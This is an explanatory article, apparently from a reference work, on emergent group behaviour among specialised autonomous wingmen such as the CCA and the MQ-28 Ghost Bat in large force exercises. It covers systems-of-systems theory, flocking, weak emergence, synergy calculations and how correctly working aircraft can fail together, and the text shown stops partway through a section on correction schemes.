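# Emergent behaviour among specialised autonomous wingmen in large force exercises, and why it is hard to predict

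## What are autonomous wingmen, large force exercises and emergent behaviour?

An autonomous wingman is an uncrewed aircraft that carries out tasks set by a human commander, usually the pilot of a crewed fighter in the same formation. The commander assigns a task, such as searching an area or attacking a target, and software handles the flying and much of the tactics. The US Air Force calls both these aircraft and its programme for them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Other countries have similar projects, such as the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed initially for the Royal Australian Air Force.

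A large force exercise is a training or test event in which many aircraft of different types fly one combined mission, usually against a simulated enemy. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members and that no member shows alone. A traffic jam is a familiar example, since a single car on an empty road cannot form one.

Air forces have begun to send autonomous wingmen into large force exercises. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported on 3 December that two aircraft of each CCA type had left Nevada for Emerald Flag in Florida, the programme's first large force exercise. Aircraft with different jobs and software may achieve things there that none could achieve alone, and may also do things that no test of a single aircraft would have shown. As of early December 2026 the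 Air Force has published no results from the event, so most of what outsiders can say about groups of wingmen rests on theory, simulation and experience with other kinds of agent.

### How a wingman differs from older drones

Uncrewed military aircraft are decades old, but most of them are not wingmen in this sense. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the US Air Force's purchases of fighters and CCAs, explained the difference at a panel in February 2026, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026). A pilot on the ground controls a Predator or a Reaper throughout its flight. A Global Hawk flies itself along waypoints, which are positions that its operators set beforehand. Like a Global Hawk, a CCA must be able to take off, follow a route and land, but in contested airspace it must also choose and carry out tactics as the situation changes.

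Cropsey said that a Global Hawk's operators delegate only the flying, whereas a CCA's commander delegates much more. Air Force officers call that commander the "quarterback", after the player who directs an American football team's attack. Helfrich thought "coach" might sometimes be the better word, because the pilot calls the plays for a group of four CCAs without steering any of them. Pilots who tried the cockpit tablet in simulators at first wanted all the information that a pilot aboard a CCA would have needed, but they asked for less as they practised. Having less information lightens the pilot's work, but it also means that the pilot watches each aircraft less closely.

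The decision to use lethal force stays with a human, which Helfrich described as a red line. The Air Force often calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous" in its announcements, which is a fair description. Control of a wingman from the cockpit is recent. Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, described the first flight in which an F-22 pilot directed one of the new aircraft.

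### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

A CCA runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy is the safety-critical software that flies the aircraft from take-off to landing. Mission autonomy, which is updated separately, chooses and carries out tactics within the limits set by flight autonomy. If a fighter pilot orders a wingman to search a stretch of coast, mission autonomy plans the search, processes the sensor data and chooses each manoeuvre. Flight autonomy then moves the control surfaces to carry out the manoeuvre, provided the aircraft can make it safely.

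Flight and mission autonomy are separated so that developers can replace mission autonomy quickly. Flight autonomy falls under airworthiness rules, and engineers change it rarely and carefully. Mission autonomy is outside the safety-critical part, and Helfrich wants developers eventually to replace it overnight or between sorties. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, reports the same ambition at the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which will try out the aircraft. The unit wants to fly, criticise the results, send the fixes and return the next day with better software. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, compares the process to training a student pilot, who learns to hold position and avoid traffic before learning to fight.

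This division protects each aircraft from its own bad tactical choices. It offers much less protection when every aircraft is flying safely but their tactics fit badly together. Frequent updates also matter, because a wingman that returns to an exercise with new mission autonomy may behave differently while looking the same to every other pilot.

### The CCA programme in late 2026

The programme's first phase, Increment 1, has two airframes, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, a much younger firm. The prototypes' designations begin with a Y. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the Air Force named the FQ-42 "Vengeance" and the FQ-44 "Fury" in September.

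In June 2026, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service ordered both airframes into production, four months early, and bought the mission autonomy separately. Six vendors won places in a pool from which the Air Force can license software at any time over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received production options, which pay for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to name a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

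The announced plan was for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. By September the target had risen to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

Buying aircraft and software separately only works if any vendor's software can run on any aircraft. The government therefore wrote and owns a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which every vendor must follow. The US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) presents the standard as a guard against "vendor lock", where a customer cannot change supplier. The first pairings put Collins software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44. In February, Collins's software, Sidekick, controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours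 while a ground operator gave it commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). Shield AI's software, Hivemind, flew on Anduril's YFQ-44 later that month.

This freedom to combine airframes with different vendors' software benefits buyers but makes a group's behaviour harder to foresee. Two airframes and six vendors allow twelve kinds of wingman, which can form 78 different pairs, counting pairs of the same kind. Choosing a primary provider will reduce that number in practice, but successive software versions will increase it again. A common standard determines whether a program can run on an aircraft, but not whether programs on two aircraft will choose compatible manoeuvres.

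### Specialised roles

A group of wingmen becomes more interesting, and harder to foresee, when its members have different jobs. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force taps Anduril, General Atomics for loyal wingman fleet* (2026) lists intelligence gathering, electronic warfare, air-to-air combat and strike among the missions that CCAs are to fly beside F-22s, F-35s and the future F-47. In terms of what each aircraft contributes to a group, the roles come down to these:

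- A sensing aircraft carries radar, cameras or radio receivers, and reports what it detects to the others.
- A jamming aircraft transmits radio energy that hides its teammates from enemy radar or disrupts enemy communications.
- A relay aircraft passes messages between aircraft that cannot reach each other directly, because of distance, terrain or jamming.
- A weapons carrier brings missiles or bombs to the fight and releases them when a human has authorised it.

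The public evidence from CCA flights so far mostly concerns firing weapons. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target. The US Air Force's list of programme milestones, which runs to August, includes this launch but no comparable flight test of sensing, jamming or relaying. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported a launch by the other CCA type on 2 December. An aircraft's role can also change. Anduril advertises the YFQ-44A as able to take different mission systems, software and payloads, so two aircraft that look alike may have different roles on the same day.

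### How a large force exercise works

Planners start from a mission that no single squadron could fly, for example an attack on a defended airfield. They divide the force into packages, which are groups of aircraft that share a task or a time over the target. One package may sweep ahead for enemy fighters, another may suppress ground radars and missile sites, and the bombers follow, so each package depends on the timing of the others.

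With so many aircraft flying together, the first concern is preventing collisions. Planners assign each flight a block, a band of altitude reserved for it in a given area and period. One flight might have 20,000 to 24,000 feet, with the next flight above it. Aircraft that must share or cross a block keep a minimum separation, and pilots, controllers and onboard equipment all monitor for breaches.

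A simulated enemy then tries to disrupt the plan. Other crews fly as hostile fighters, and ground stations transmit signals that imitate missile batteries. Most shots are calculated rather than fired. An aircraft counted as shot down leaves the fight or re-enters under agreed rules, so the exercise can continue despite losses that would end real operations.

The debrief follows, and for many crews it is the most useful part. Participants reconstruct the flight from recordings, find the moments when the plan failed, and ask each other what they saw and why they acted as they did.

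Autonomous wingmen complicate every stage of this. According to Cantwell, Air Force officers argue that the quarterback is not the only person who must trust a CCA. Every flight in a large strike package has to rely on it to stay in its block, keep its separation and behave predictably, and most of those pilots cannot give it orders. An uncrewed aircraft also cannot attend the debrief, so Jensen wants tools that can describe in "pilot language" what the autonomy did and why. Helfrich's team already uses a simulation environment to replay the software's commands and the inputs that led to them, which Helfrich says explains a lot but not everything.

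Emerald Flag, which the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base has led since 2020, is more a test event than a traditional combat training exercise. It focuses on networks and on command and control, and other services often take part.

### Systems of systems

Engineers have a name for a whole of this kind. A system of systems is made of parts that are built, run and updated independently and are useful on their own. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, give the five marks that the field has settled on, and illustrate them with drones that belong to several city councils and fly together to watch for floods:

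- Operational independence: each drone can carry out missions for its own council.
- Managerial independence: each council manages its own drones and may change them in ways that nobody foresaw when they first flew together.
- Geographical distribution: the drones are physically apart and exchange only information.
- Evolutionary development: councils add drones, retire them and improve them, so the whole is never finished.
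- Emergent behaviour: the drones form a flock, split it and rejoin it, which none could do alone.

In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), the engineer Mark Maier used only the first two of these five to distinguish systems of systems from other systems, though people commonly trace all five to him. He rejected geographical distribution as a test, pointing out that whether an air defence network covers a region or a single warship makes little difference to how one should design it. It matters far more whether the radars, missile batteries and command posts can work separately, and whether they do.

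A fleet of CCAs is a borderline system of systems by Maier's tests. One service buys the aircraft, and they answer to one commander in flight. But different firms write the software, and the Air Force has made it possible for each program to change on its own schedule. The exercise as a whole meets the tests much more easily, because squadrons and services bring aircraft that they bought for their own purposes and take them home afterwards. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* also counts combined joint military operations among the standard examples.

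Maier also distinguished systems of systems by who has authority. A "directed" system has a central management that runs it for a set purpose, as most air defence networks do. In a "collaborative" system, such as the Internet, the centre can agree on standards but cannot compel anyone to follow them. A "virtual" system, for which Maier's example is a national economy, has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Mistaking one kind for another is dangerous, because builders who believe they direct a collaborative system have less control than they suppose. An exercise director can order a squadron into a certain altitude block, but nobody can order two firms to write the same assumption into their software if neither knows it has made one.

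Maier's most important point, in his view, was that the architecture of a system of systems consists of its interfaces. The designer's greatest opportunities and dangers both lie there. In military systems, part of the interface is the set of assumptions that operators learn in their common training about how to act when their orders don't cover a situation. Human wingmen from different squadrons share these assumptions before they meet, whereas programs from different vendors have only what their developers, or the government's standard, put into them.

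### Flocking: a group behaviour from individual rules

A well-known demonstration of emergent behaviour comes from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a way to make simulated birds, which he called "boids", move as a flock. Each boid responds only to its near neighbours and follows three rules: avoid colliding with them, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. A flock forms when many boids follow these rules together, even though no boid leads and none of the rules describes a flock.

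Enloe, in *Designing for Doctrine*, proposes the same approach for military drones. In a stadium light show, a central computer tells each drone where to be, so the show depends on the link to that computer. A swarm that runs on local rules can carry on when an enemy jams the link or shoots down some of its members, since no drone needs to know about all the others. The designer shapes the group's behaviour by setting the rules for each drone. Enloe calls the result a "controllable emergent behavior", but admits that its execution is less precise.

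A toy model, which no CCA uses to fly, shows how a group property can come out of individual rules. Two boids fly side by side, *d* metres apart. The avoidance rule pushes each away from the other with an acceleration of 400/*d* metres per second squared, and the rule about staying close pulls each towards the other with an acceleration of 0.01 × *d*. At 100 metres the push is 4 and the pull is 1, so they move apart. At 400 metres the push is 1 and the pull is 4, so they close up. At 200 metres both are 2 and cancel, and the speed-matching rule damps any swinging back and forth. The pair therefore settles at 200 metres, although neither boid's rules specify that distance. A boid tested alone flies straight on because all three rules need neighbours to act on, so even an accurate test of one boid does not show how the pair will behave.

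A second programmer might build one of the two boids differently. Boid A keeps the rules above, while boid B has a stronger avoidance rule, 1,600/*d*, so that two boids of B's kind would settle at 400 metres. Each design works alone and with a copy of itself, but when A is paired with B, the gap settles at about 316 metres. That distance is too wide for A, which accelerates towards B, and too narrow for B, which accelerates away from A. Both accelerate at 1.9 metres per second squared in the same direction, so the gap stays constant while the pair goes faster and faster, with A chasing B, until something else stops them.

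### Weak emergence: when only a simulation will do

Algebra was enough to predict the chase, but it would not be enough with fifty aircraft, obstacles and an enemy. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) based a definition of emergence on this difference, wanting one that scientists could use. Older philosophical accounts often required the whole to have causal powers over its parts that the parts and their interactions could not explain, which Bedau found "uncomfortably like magic". Under Bedau's weaker definition, a state of a system is emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts and the external conditions acting on the system, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step to see what happens.

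Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Its only rules are that at each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Yet a pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, changes and spreads for 1,103 steps before it settles in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The only known way to find this out is to run the rules. There is also a proof that no procedure can determine, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle.

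Weakly emergent behaviour is therefore predictable in the sense that anyone who has the rules and the starting position can run the simulation and see the result. By running it from many random starting grids, one can also measure how often a certain travelling pattern, the glider, soon appears. Similarly, an analyst might learn how often a group of wingmen completes a mission and still be unable to say what it will do on a particular one. The analyst would then know the group's reliability, which is how often a system does what is required under stated conditions, but the group would still lack predictability, which is how well an observer can say beforehand what a system will do in given conditions.

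The Game of Life is easier to predict than an exercise in one respect, because nothing enters the grid from outside once it has started. Bedau observed that forecasting an open system would require knowing every accidental influence in advance, so its emergent states are predictable only "in principle". An exercise is a very open system, because the weather changes, human pilots change their minds, and the simulated enemy deliberately makes the task harder.

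Philosophers have questioned whether the definition describes the world or only the limits of human knowledge. Bedau meant it to describe the world. He held that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate the system, but conceded that this usually hasn't been proved for particular cases, including the R pentomino. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer an objection Wilson raised in 2013, that a definition based on what can be derived can only concern knowledge. The answer makes little practical difference to a mission planner, who has to run the simulation whether a shortcut is impossible or just undiscovered.

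### Can anyone design for the unexpected?

Designers of a system of systems rely on emergent behaviour to accomplish the mission. Cavalcante and colleagues point out that if emergent behaviour is by definition unexpected, these designers have to design for "expected (by design) unexpected (emergent) behavior", which sounds like a contradiction.

Dropping unexpectedness from the definition of emergence solves this problem. Cavalcante and colleagues hold that an observer who knew how each drone behaves could still not deduce that the drones would flock. That is true if the observer has only tested drones one at a time, as the lone boid showed, but anyone who has the drones' rules can simulate a group and watch the flock form. Flocking is emergent because it comes from the interactions between drones, and it remains emergent after observers have learned to expect it, as they have with starlings.

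A malfunction occurs when a part fails to do what its specification requires. A wingman's engine stopping is a malfunction, and it would have happened with no other aircraft nearby. If a wingman turns left when its pilot expected it to turn right, the cause may be neither malfunction nor emergence; the pilot may not have read the latest software notes. The chase between boids A and B involves no malfunction. Investigators can often tell these cases apart by replaying the flight in simulation with the other aircraft removed. If the odd behaviour remains, its cause lies in the one aircraft. If it disappears, and each aircraft met its specification throughout, the cause is the interaction between the aircraft. Some cases are mixed, such as when a faulty altimeter in one aircraft sets off a chain of correct reactions in five others.

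Whether the commander wants an emergent behaviour is independent of whether anyone expected it. The examples below are invented.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | A sensing wingman tracks a target, and a weapons carrier with its own radar switched off fires on it, as the planners intended. | Wingmen spread out to keep their separation and so observe an enemy jammer from several sides at once, which fixes its position better than anyone had planned. |
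| **Unwanted** | Wingmen that reach a narrow air corridor together keep their separation and have to queue, a delay for which the planners have left time. | Two wingmen with different spacing rules, each sound when flown with its twin, chase each other out of their assigned airspace. |

Which column a behaviour belongs in depends on who is looking and when. Once an engineer has done the calculation for boids A and B, the chase moves from the right-hand column to the left, but it stays in the bottom row until somebody changes one of the rules.

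## How can specialised wingmen achieve more together than apart?

Air forces that buy wingmen for different jobs expect a mixed group to achieve more than its members could separately. Synergy measures that gain. If *v* is the chance that a mission succeeds, the synergy of two aircraft, A and B, is:

*v*(A and B together) − *v*(A alone) − *v*(B alone)

For a larger group, the result is the group's joint score minus every member's separate score. It can be negative when members duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

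### Three tasks, three aircraft

Suppose a mission consists of three tasks: finding a target, jamming the radar that protects it, and hitting it. If any task fails, the mission fails. A specialist succeeds at its own task with probability 0.9 and at each of the others with probability 0.1. A generalist succeeds at each task with probability 0.6. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the mission is the product of the three probabilities.

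| Team | One aircraft alone | All three together | After losing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialists** | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| **Generalists** | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

The specialists' separate scores add up to only 0.027, so their synergy is 0.702. The generalists do not hinder each other, but their synergy is −0.432 because one generalist does as well as three.

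If the enemy shoots down one specialist and another takes over its task, the team's score falls by 0.648, to well below the generalists' score. The team had gained exactly the same amount when its third specialist joined, so synergy and fragility have the same source. If the team may lose one aircraft before the tasks begin, but never more than one, specialists still do better on average unless the chance of that loss exceeds about 79 per cent.

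The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but heavy enemy jamming could spoil all three at once. Even if the tasks are linked, a full team of specialists still outperforms a full team of generalists. The specialists have a 10 per cent chance of failing each task, so their chance of failing at least one is at most 30 per cent, and they complete the mission at least 70 per cent of the time. The generalists complete each task 60 per cent of the time, so they cannot complete the mission more often than that.

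It also assumes that an aircraft with three tasks does each as well as if it had only one. This overstates how well lone aircraft and depleted teams perform, since no aircraft can search one valley while jamming a radar in the next. With a realistic workload, flying together would bring a larger gain.

A less obvious assumption is that each task gets one attempt by one aircraft. If all three aircraft can try every task, and one success is enough, the probability that the generalists fail at a task is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Their mission score rises to 0.820, while the specialists' rises only to 0.776. Whether specialists are worth having therefore depends on the mission as well as the aircraft.

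### Where the gain comes from

Complementary sensing is the most obvious way wingmen gain from working together. A receiver that picks up an enemy radar gives its direction but not its distance, so the radar could be anywhere along a line. At a range of 100 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts that line about 1.7 kilometres to one side. If a second aircraft, also 100 kilometres from the radar, takes a bearing at right angles to the first, the pair can locate the radar to within about 1.7 kilometres each way. A lone aircraft would have to fly a long way to get the same fix, and the radar might switch off or move in the meantime.

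Dividing the labour lets each aircraft leave out equipment that its teammates carry. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024) describes a July 2023 wargame in which three teams on the American side used CCAs as sensors, decoys, jammers and weapon launchers. The Mitchell Institute, which ran the wargame, concluded in *The Need For CCAs for Disruptive Air Warfare* (2024) that a family of different CCAs would increase combat effectiveness. This is informed opinion rather than measurement, because a tabletop wargame records what experienced players think would happen.

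A group can also spread its risk. In the same institute's wargames, large numbers of CCAs made China use up many missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*. Australia wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, and each Ghost Bat costs a tenth as much as a crewed one. The minister Pat Conroy added at the announcement, transcribed in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), that an adversary would not know whether a given Ghost Bat was there to sense or to fight. If an enemy cannot tell one fighter from its three wingmen and fires a single missile at random, the fighter is the target one time in four. Specialisation weakens this protection if the enemy can recognise the roles. A jamming aircraft reveals its role by transmitting, and an enemy who knows the group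 has only one jammer will shoot at it first.

The last source of synergy is reassignment after a loss. Software can give a surviving aircraft a new role within seconds, but not the hardware it lacks, such as a radar. In the example above, the depleted team scores only 0.081 because the substitute is bad at the missing task. A fourth aircraft, a generalist held in reserve, would raise that to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. A planner can therefore recover some robustness by adding a spare, even though it looks wasteful when nothing goes wrong.

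### Combined arms in a simulated battle

Soldiers have long used the term "combined arms" for different types of force supporting each other. Wilson, King and Peterson (2022), in *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams*, asked whether such tactics could arise among simple simulated robots with no central controller. They built a two-dimensional battle simulator with three types of robot. Scouts were fast and could see 150 metres but had no weapons. Artillery could hit targets 200 metres away but had no sensors. Tanks could see and shoot, but only to 100 metres.

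The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which copies natural selection, to develop the tactics instead of writing them themselves. They started with 100 random teams. Each team played ten rounds, and the algorithm scored it mostly on wins and partly on how many robots and how much energy it had left. The algorithm kept the best ten teams and replaced the rest with combinations of those ten or with new random teams. It repeated this 100 times in each run, and the two opposing sides took turns evolving over eleven runs.

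The three scenarios took place on a flat, empty map 200 metres square. In one, five defenders had to keep two attackers out of a zone for 25 seconds. The fittest defending teams consistently evolved into one scout and four artillery robots, with the scout reporting the attackers' positions and the artillery firing at them. In another, defenders had to protect one robot from four attackers. They evolved a decoy tactic in which a tank charged the enemy artillery and drew its fire while the defenders' own artillery shot back. In the third, each side tried to destroy the other. Attacks from several directions at once appeared in all three scenarios.

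The scout and the artillery are an extreme case of synergy, since neither can find and hit an enemy alone. But Wilson and colleagues built that dependence into the robots. They identified the tactics by watching the evolved teams and comparing their behaviour with US Army and Marine Corps definitions of combined arms. The study is good evidence that different kinds of agents can develop a useful division of labour without anyone scripting it, but it gives no figure for the gain, such as how often mixed teams beat uniform ones.

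It also mentions a drawback of specialisation. King had found in 2018 that a simulated swarm of separate "observer" and "tracker" robots spread out better than a uniform swarm but detected fewer targets. A tracker could replace another tracker but not an observer.

### When does diversity pay?

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a mathematical answer. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule combines the agents' efforts on each task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into a team reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the team can earn when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best it can earn when they must all divide it the same way.

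Take three agents and three tasks. Suppose that a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent gives it, and that the team's reward is its lowest task score. Identical agents can do no better than to give a third of their effort to each task, for a reward of 1/3. Agents that each take a different task earn 1, so the gain from diversity is 2/3. Other rules remove the gain:

- If a task's score is the smallest effort that any agent gives it, everyone must contribute to everything, and specialists earn nothing.
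- If a task's score is the average effort, specialists and identical agents both earn 1/3.
- If the team's reward is its highest task score, all the agents can work on the same task and earn the full reward without differing at all.

In general, whether diversity helps depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is shared less equally. If the score always rises, diversity helps, unless the best uniform plan is for every agent to work on a single task. If the score never rises, diversity brings no gain. By this reasoning, specialists have an advantage in a mission that needs one good jammer, one good sensor and one good shot, but not in one that needs every aircraft to fire at the same moment to overwhelm a defence. Their advantage also depends on the limit on each aircraft's effort. In the earlier example, specialists lost their advantage when every aircraft could try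 every task, because none had to choose.

Amir and colleagues checked the theory with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. With four agents and four tasks, the gains from diversity matched the predictions. In simulated games of navigation and tag, where agents had to move to do their tasks, the theory still predicted which rules would reward diversity, though not always by how much. When agents running identical software could observe each other well enough, they took different roles by themselves, and giving each agent its own software no longer helped. Wingmen could therefore divide labour while running the same program, although they may still need different equipment.

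Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied how bottlenecks affect specialisation. Two cooks who each make whole soups can work twice as fast as one, unless they have to share a single pot. If half the work needs that pot, a second all-round cook speeds up only the other half, and the pair works 1.33 times as fast as one cook. It may then be better for one to cook while the other fetches and serves. The researchers trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of a simulated kitchen. Agents tended to specialise less when the layout and recipe allowed more parallel work (a correlation of −0.486). The correlation was stronger, at −0.667, in a smaller experiment that held the size of the kitchen constant. A single safe corridor into defended airspace might be a similar bottleneck for wingmen, and so favour specialisation.

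When the learning problem grew larger, agents in the kitchens tended to specialise even where all-rounders would in theory have been faster, apparently because a narrow role is easier to learn. A team that comes to specialise through training is therefore not always the best one for the job.

### Learned teamwork in simulated air combat

Researchers have found similar effects in simulated air combat. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained a pair of simulated F-16s to fight another pair at long range. The pair shared a team reward that rose when they pointed at their opponents while the opponents pointed away. In early trials with individual rewards, the aircraft had pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. With the team reward, they began to manoeuvre together without being programmed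 to cooperate. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and other behaviour from their own training. However, the fight took place at a constant altitude, and the opponents followed fixed rules.

*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave two simulated aircraft software that assigned them the roles of leader and supporter and could change those roles at fixed intervals. In one recorded fight, the supporter flew straight ahead to draw enemy fire while the leader attacked from the side. As the threat fell, the supporter turned to attack as well. The team's win rate peaked at 87 per cent in training and averaged 69.9 per cent against teams trained by other methods. The researchers present both the baiting and the pair's habit of concentrating fire on one enemy as emergent. The concentrated fire was only partly so, because a training aid taught the aircraft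 which enemy to prefer and gave an enemy higher priority for every friendly missile already tracking it.

In both studies, the aircraft on a team differed only in what they did. Simulations of teams with different airframes are rarer. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) compared their new air combat simulator with three earlier public ones and found that none had a documented way to mix aircraft models in a single scenario. The new simulator allows it, so simulations of mixed teams may soon become more common.

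### The Ghost Bat engagement of December 2025

The best-documented flight in which a wingman and crewed aircraft combined different roles took place on 8 December 2025 over the Woomera range in South Australia. An MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone while working with an F/A-18F Super Hornet, which is a two-seat fighter, and an E-7A Wedgetail, which is a radar and command aircraft. Boeing (2025) gives the sequence:

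1. The three aircraft took off from separate locations.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the airborne Ghost Bat and oversaw the safety of the engagement.
3. The Super Hornet joined the Ghost Bat in formation, then identified and tracked the target.
4. All three aircraft shared the targeting data.
5. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120 missile, which destroyed the target.

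This cooperation was planned. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* notes that a Boeing executive had announced the plan for the shot the month before. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of Australia's air force, described the shot as the culmination of a year of demonstrations. In one of them, an operator aboard an E-7 controlled two Ghost Bats at once. The kill depended on interaction between the aircraft, so it counts as emergent in the loosest sense. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that the aircraft worked out their own division of labour, and anyone who had read the plan could have predicted the sequence without a simulation.

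The engagement showed that the links between the three aircraft worked, but it did not measure synergy. A Super Hornet can also carry the AIM-120 and could probably have destroyed the drone alone. If so, adding a Ghost Bat could hardly have raised the chance of a hit. Its advantage would show up in other measures, such as whether the crew survives when the shot has to come from a dangerous position, or how many targets the group can attack before it runs out of missiles.

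### Should weapons rely on emergence?

Two majors in a US Air Force flight test squadron, Byrnes and Olson, would go beyond planned cooperation. Their 2022 paper, *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, proposed a category of "emergent function weapons". A conventional, or "direct function", weapon contains all the logic it needs to do its job. An emergent function weapon consists of many devices, and its military function appears only when enough of them interact. One device alone would usually be useless, so almost all the value of the group would be synergy.

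One proposed example uses thousands of small sensors scattered over a battlefield, mostly perched in treetops and able to detect engine exhaust. Each would move towards traces of exhaust, so the sensors would gather around enemy vehicles even though none had a map of the area. Where enough had gathered, they would transmit, and a distant drone would turn the signals into a map of likely targets.

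Byrnes and Olson expect four benefits. Cheap devices with little power could together solve a problem that would otherwise need a powerful computer. Commanders would need less advance planning and no central control. Designers would have to plan for large numbers from the start, which should make additional devices relatively cheap to build. An enemy who captured a device would find a list of settings but no explanation of why they worked.

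Byrnes and Olson acknowledge that finding rules that produce the right group behaviour would take a large effort before production could begin, much of it manual until better design software exists. The resulting weapons might work in some environments and fail in others, and might need testing and adjustment throughout their lives. A weapon aimed at a particular enemy system could require detailed intelligence about that system. The public might see such weapons as "killer robots", which would reduce political support for the Pentagon. Byrnes and Olson concede that most weapons will remain direct function, because a proven guided bomb gains little from added complexity.

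Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, agrees that a CCA's value depends more on how well it works in a team than on its sensors and weapons. But in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022), she argues that experienced pilots and engineers should design the teamwork from the beginning, using human formations as the model. Pilots need wingmen that share their tactical priorities, accept their control and behave as they expect. On this view, an ordinary tactic that pilots can count on may be worth more than a clever one that surprises them.

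For the present generation of wingmen, Penney's approach fits better. A pilot is to direct about four CCAs, each useful alone, whereas Byrnes and Olson envisage thousands of devices that no one could direct individually. The simulations show that tactics can emerge in a team of only two. But the Brazilian pilots recognised what they saw, and Wilson and colleagues looked for tactics that matched existing doctrine, so in both cases planners could have specified much the same teamwork in advance. The case for emergence would be stronger if it produced a tactic that pilots had not thought of and that worked better than the ones they had.

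## How can aircraft that each work correctly go wrong together?

Synergy exists because aircraft affect one another, but those effects can also do harm, even when nothing has broken and no aircraft has learned faulty behaviour. In the chase between boids A and B, the trouble arose because they were designed to keep different distances. Identical aircraft running the same sound software can also fail together.

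### Corrections that add up

Suppose a group of wingmen has to follow a fighter at a set distance. They all fly at the same speed to hold formation. Each can request a change to that speed, and the software adds the requests together. At every step, each aircraft measures how far the group is from the set distance and requests a change that would remove 80% of the error by the next step. Each aircraft calculates its request without any information about the others' requests.

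One aircraft that corrects 0.8 of the error leaves 0.2 of it. With *n* aircraft, the corrections add up to 0.8*n* of the error, so each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8*n*. The table starts with a group 100 metres too far back, and a negative error means the group is too close.

| Aircraft | Multiplier | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 20 m | 4 m | 0.8 m |
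| **2** | −0.6 | −60 m | 36 m | −22 m |
| **3** | −1.4 | −140 m | 196 m | −274 m |

The error shrinks only while the corrections total less than 2. With two aircraft the total is 1.6, and with three it is 2.4, so tests with one or two aircraft would have passed. In practice the swings would stop growing when the engines reached their limits, but the group would keep surging back and forth.

The testers did have a warning, because the pair overshot before it settled and the single aircraft had not. If they had recorded the multipliers, 0.2 and −0.6, instead of just "pass" for each test, they could have seen that adding an aircraft lowered the multiplier by 0.8 and predicted −1.4 for three, although few real interactions are this regular.

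### What cures it, and what each cure costs

If each aircraft has data showing that there are three, it can request a third of its usual correction, which returns the multiplier to 0.2. But the group's stability then depends on a radio link. If jamming makes every aircraft correct as if it were alone, the multiplier returns to −1.4. If only one aircraft survives and it still requests a third of its usual correction, it removes only about 0.27 of the error at each step, which is slow but safe. An aircraft that loses contact with its teammates should therefore keep scaling its corrections as if they were still there.

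The group could instead appoint a single corrector. That keeps the full 0.8 correction whatever the size of the group, but if an enemy shoots down the corrector, the error remains until another aircraft takes over. If three aircraft lose contact and all take over, the original problem returns.

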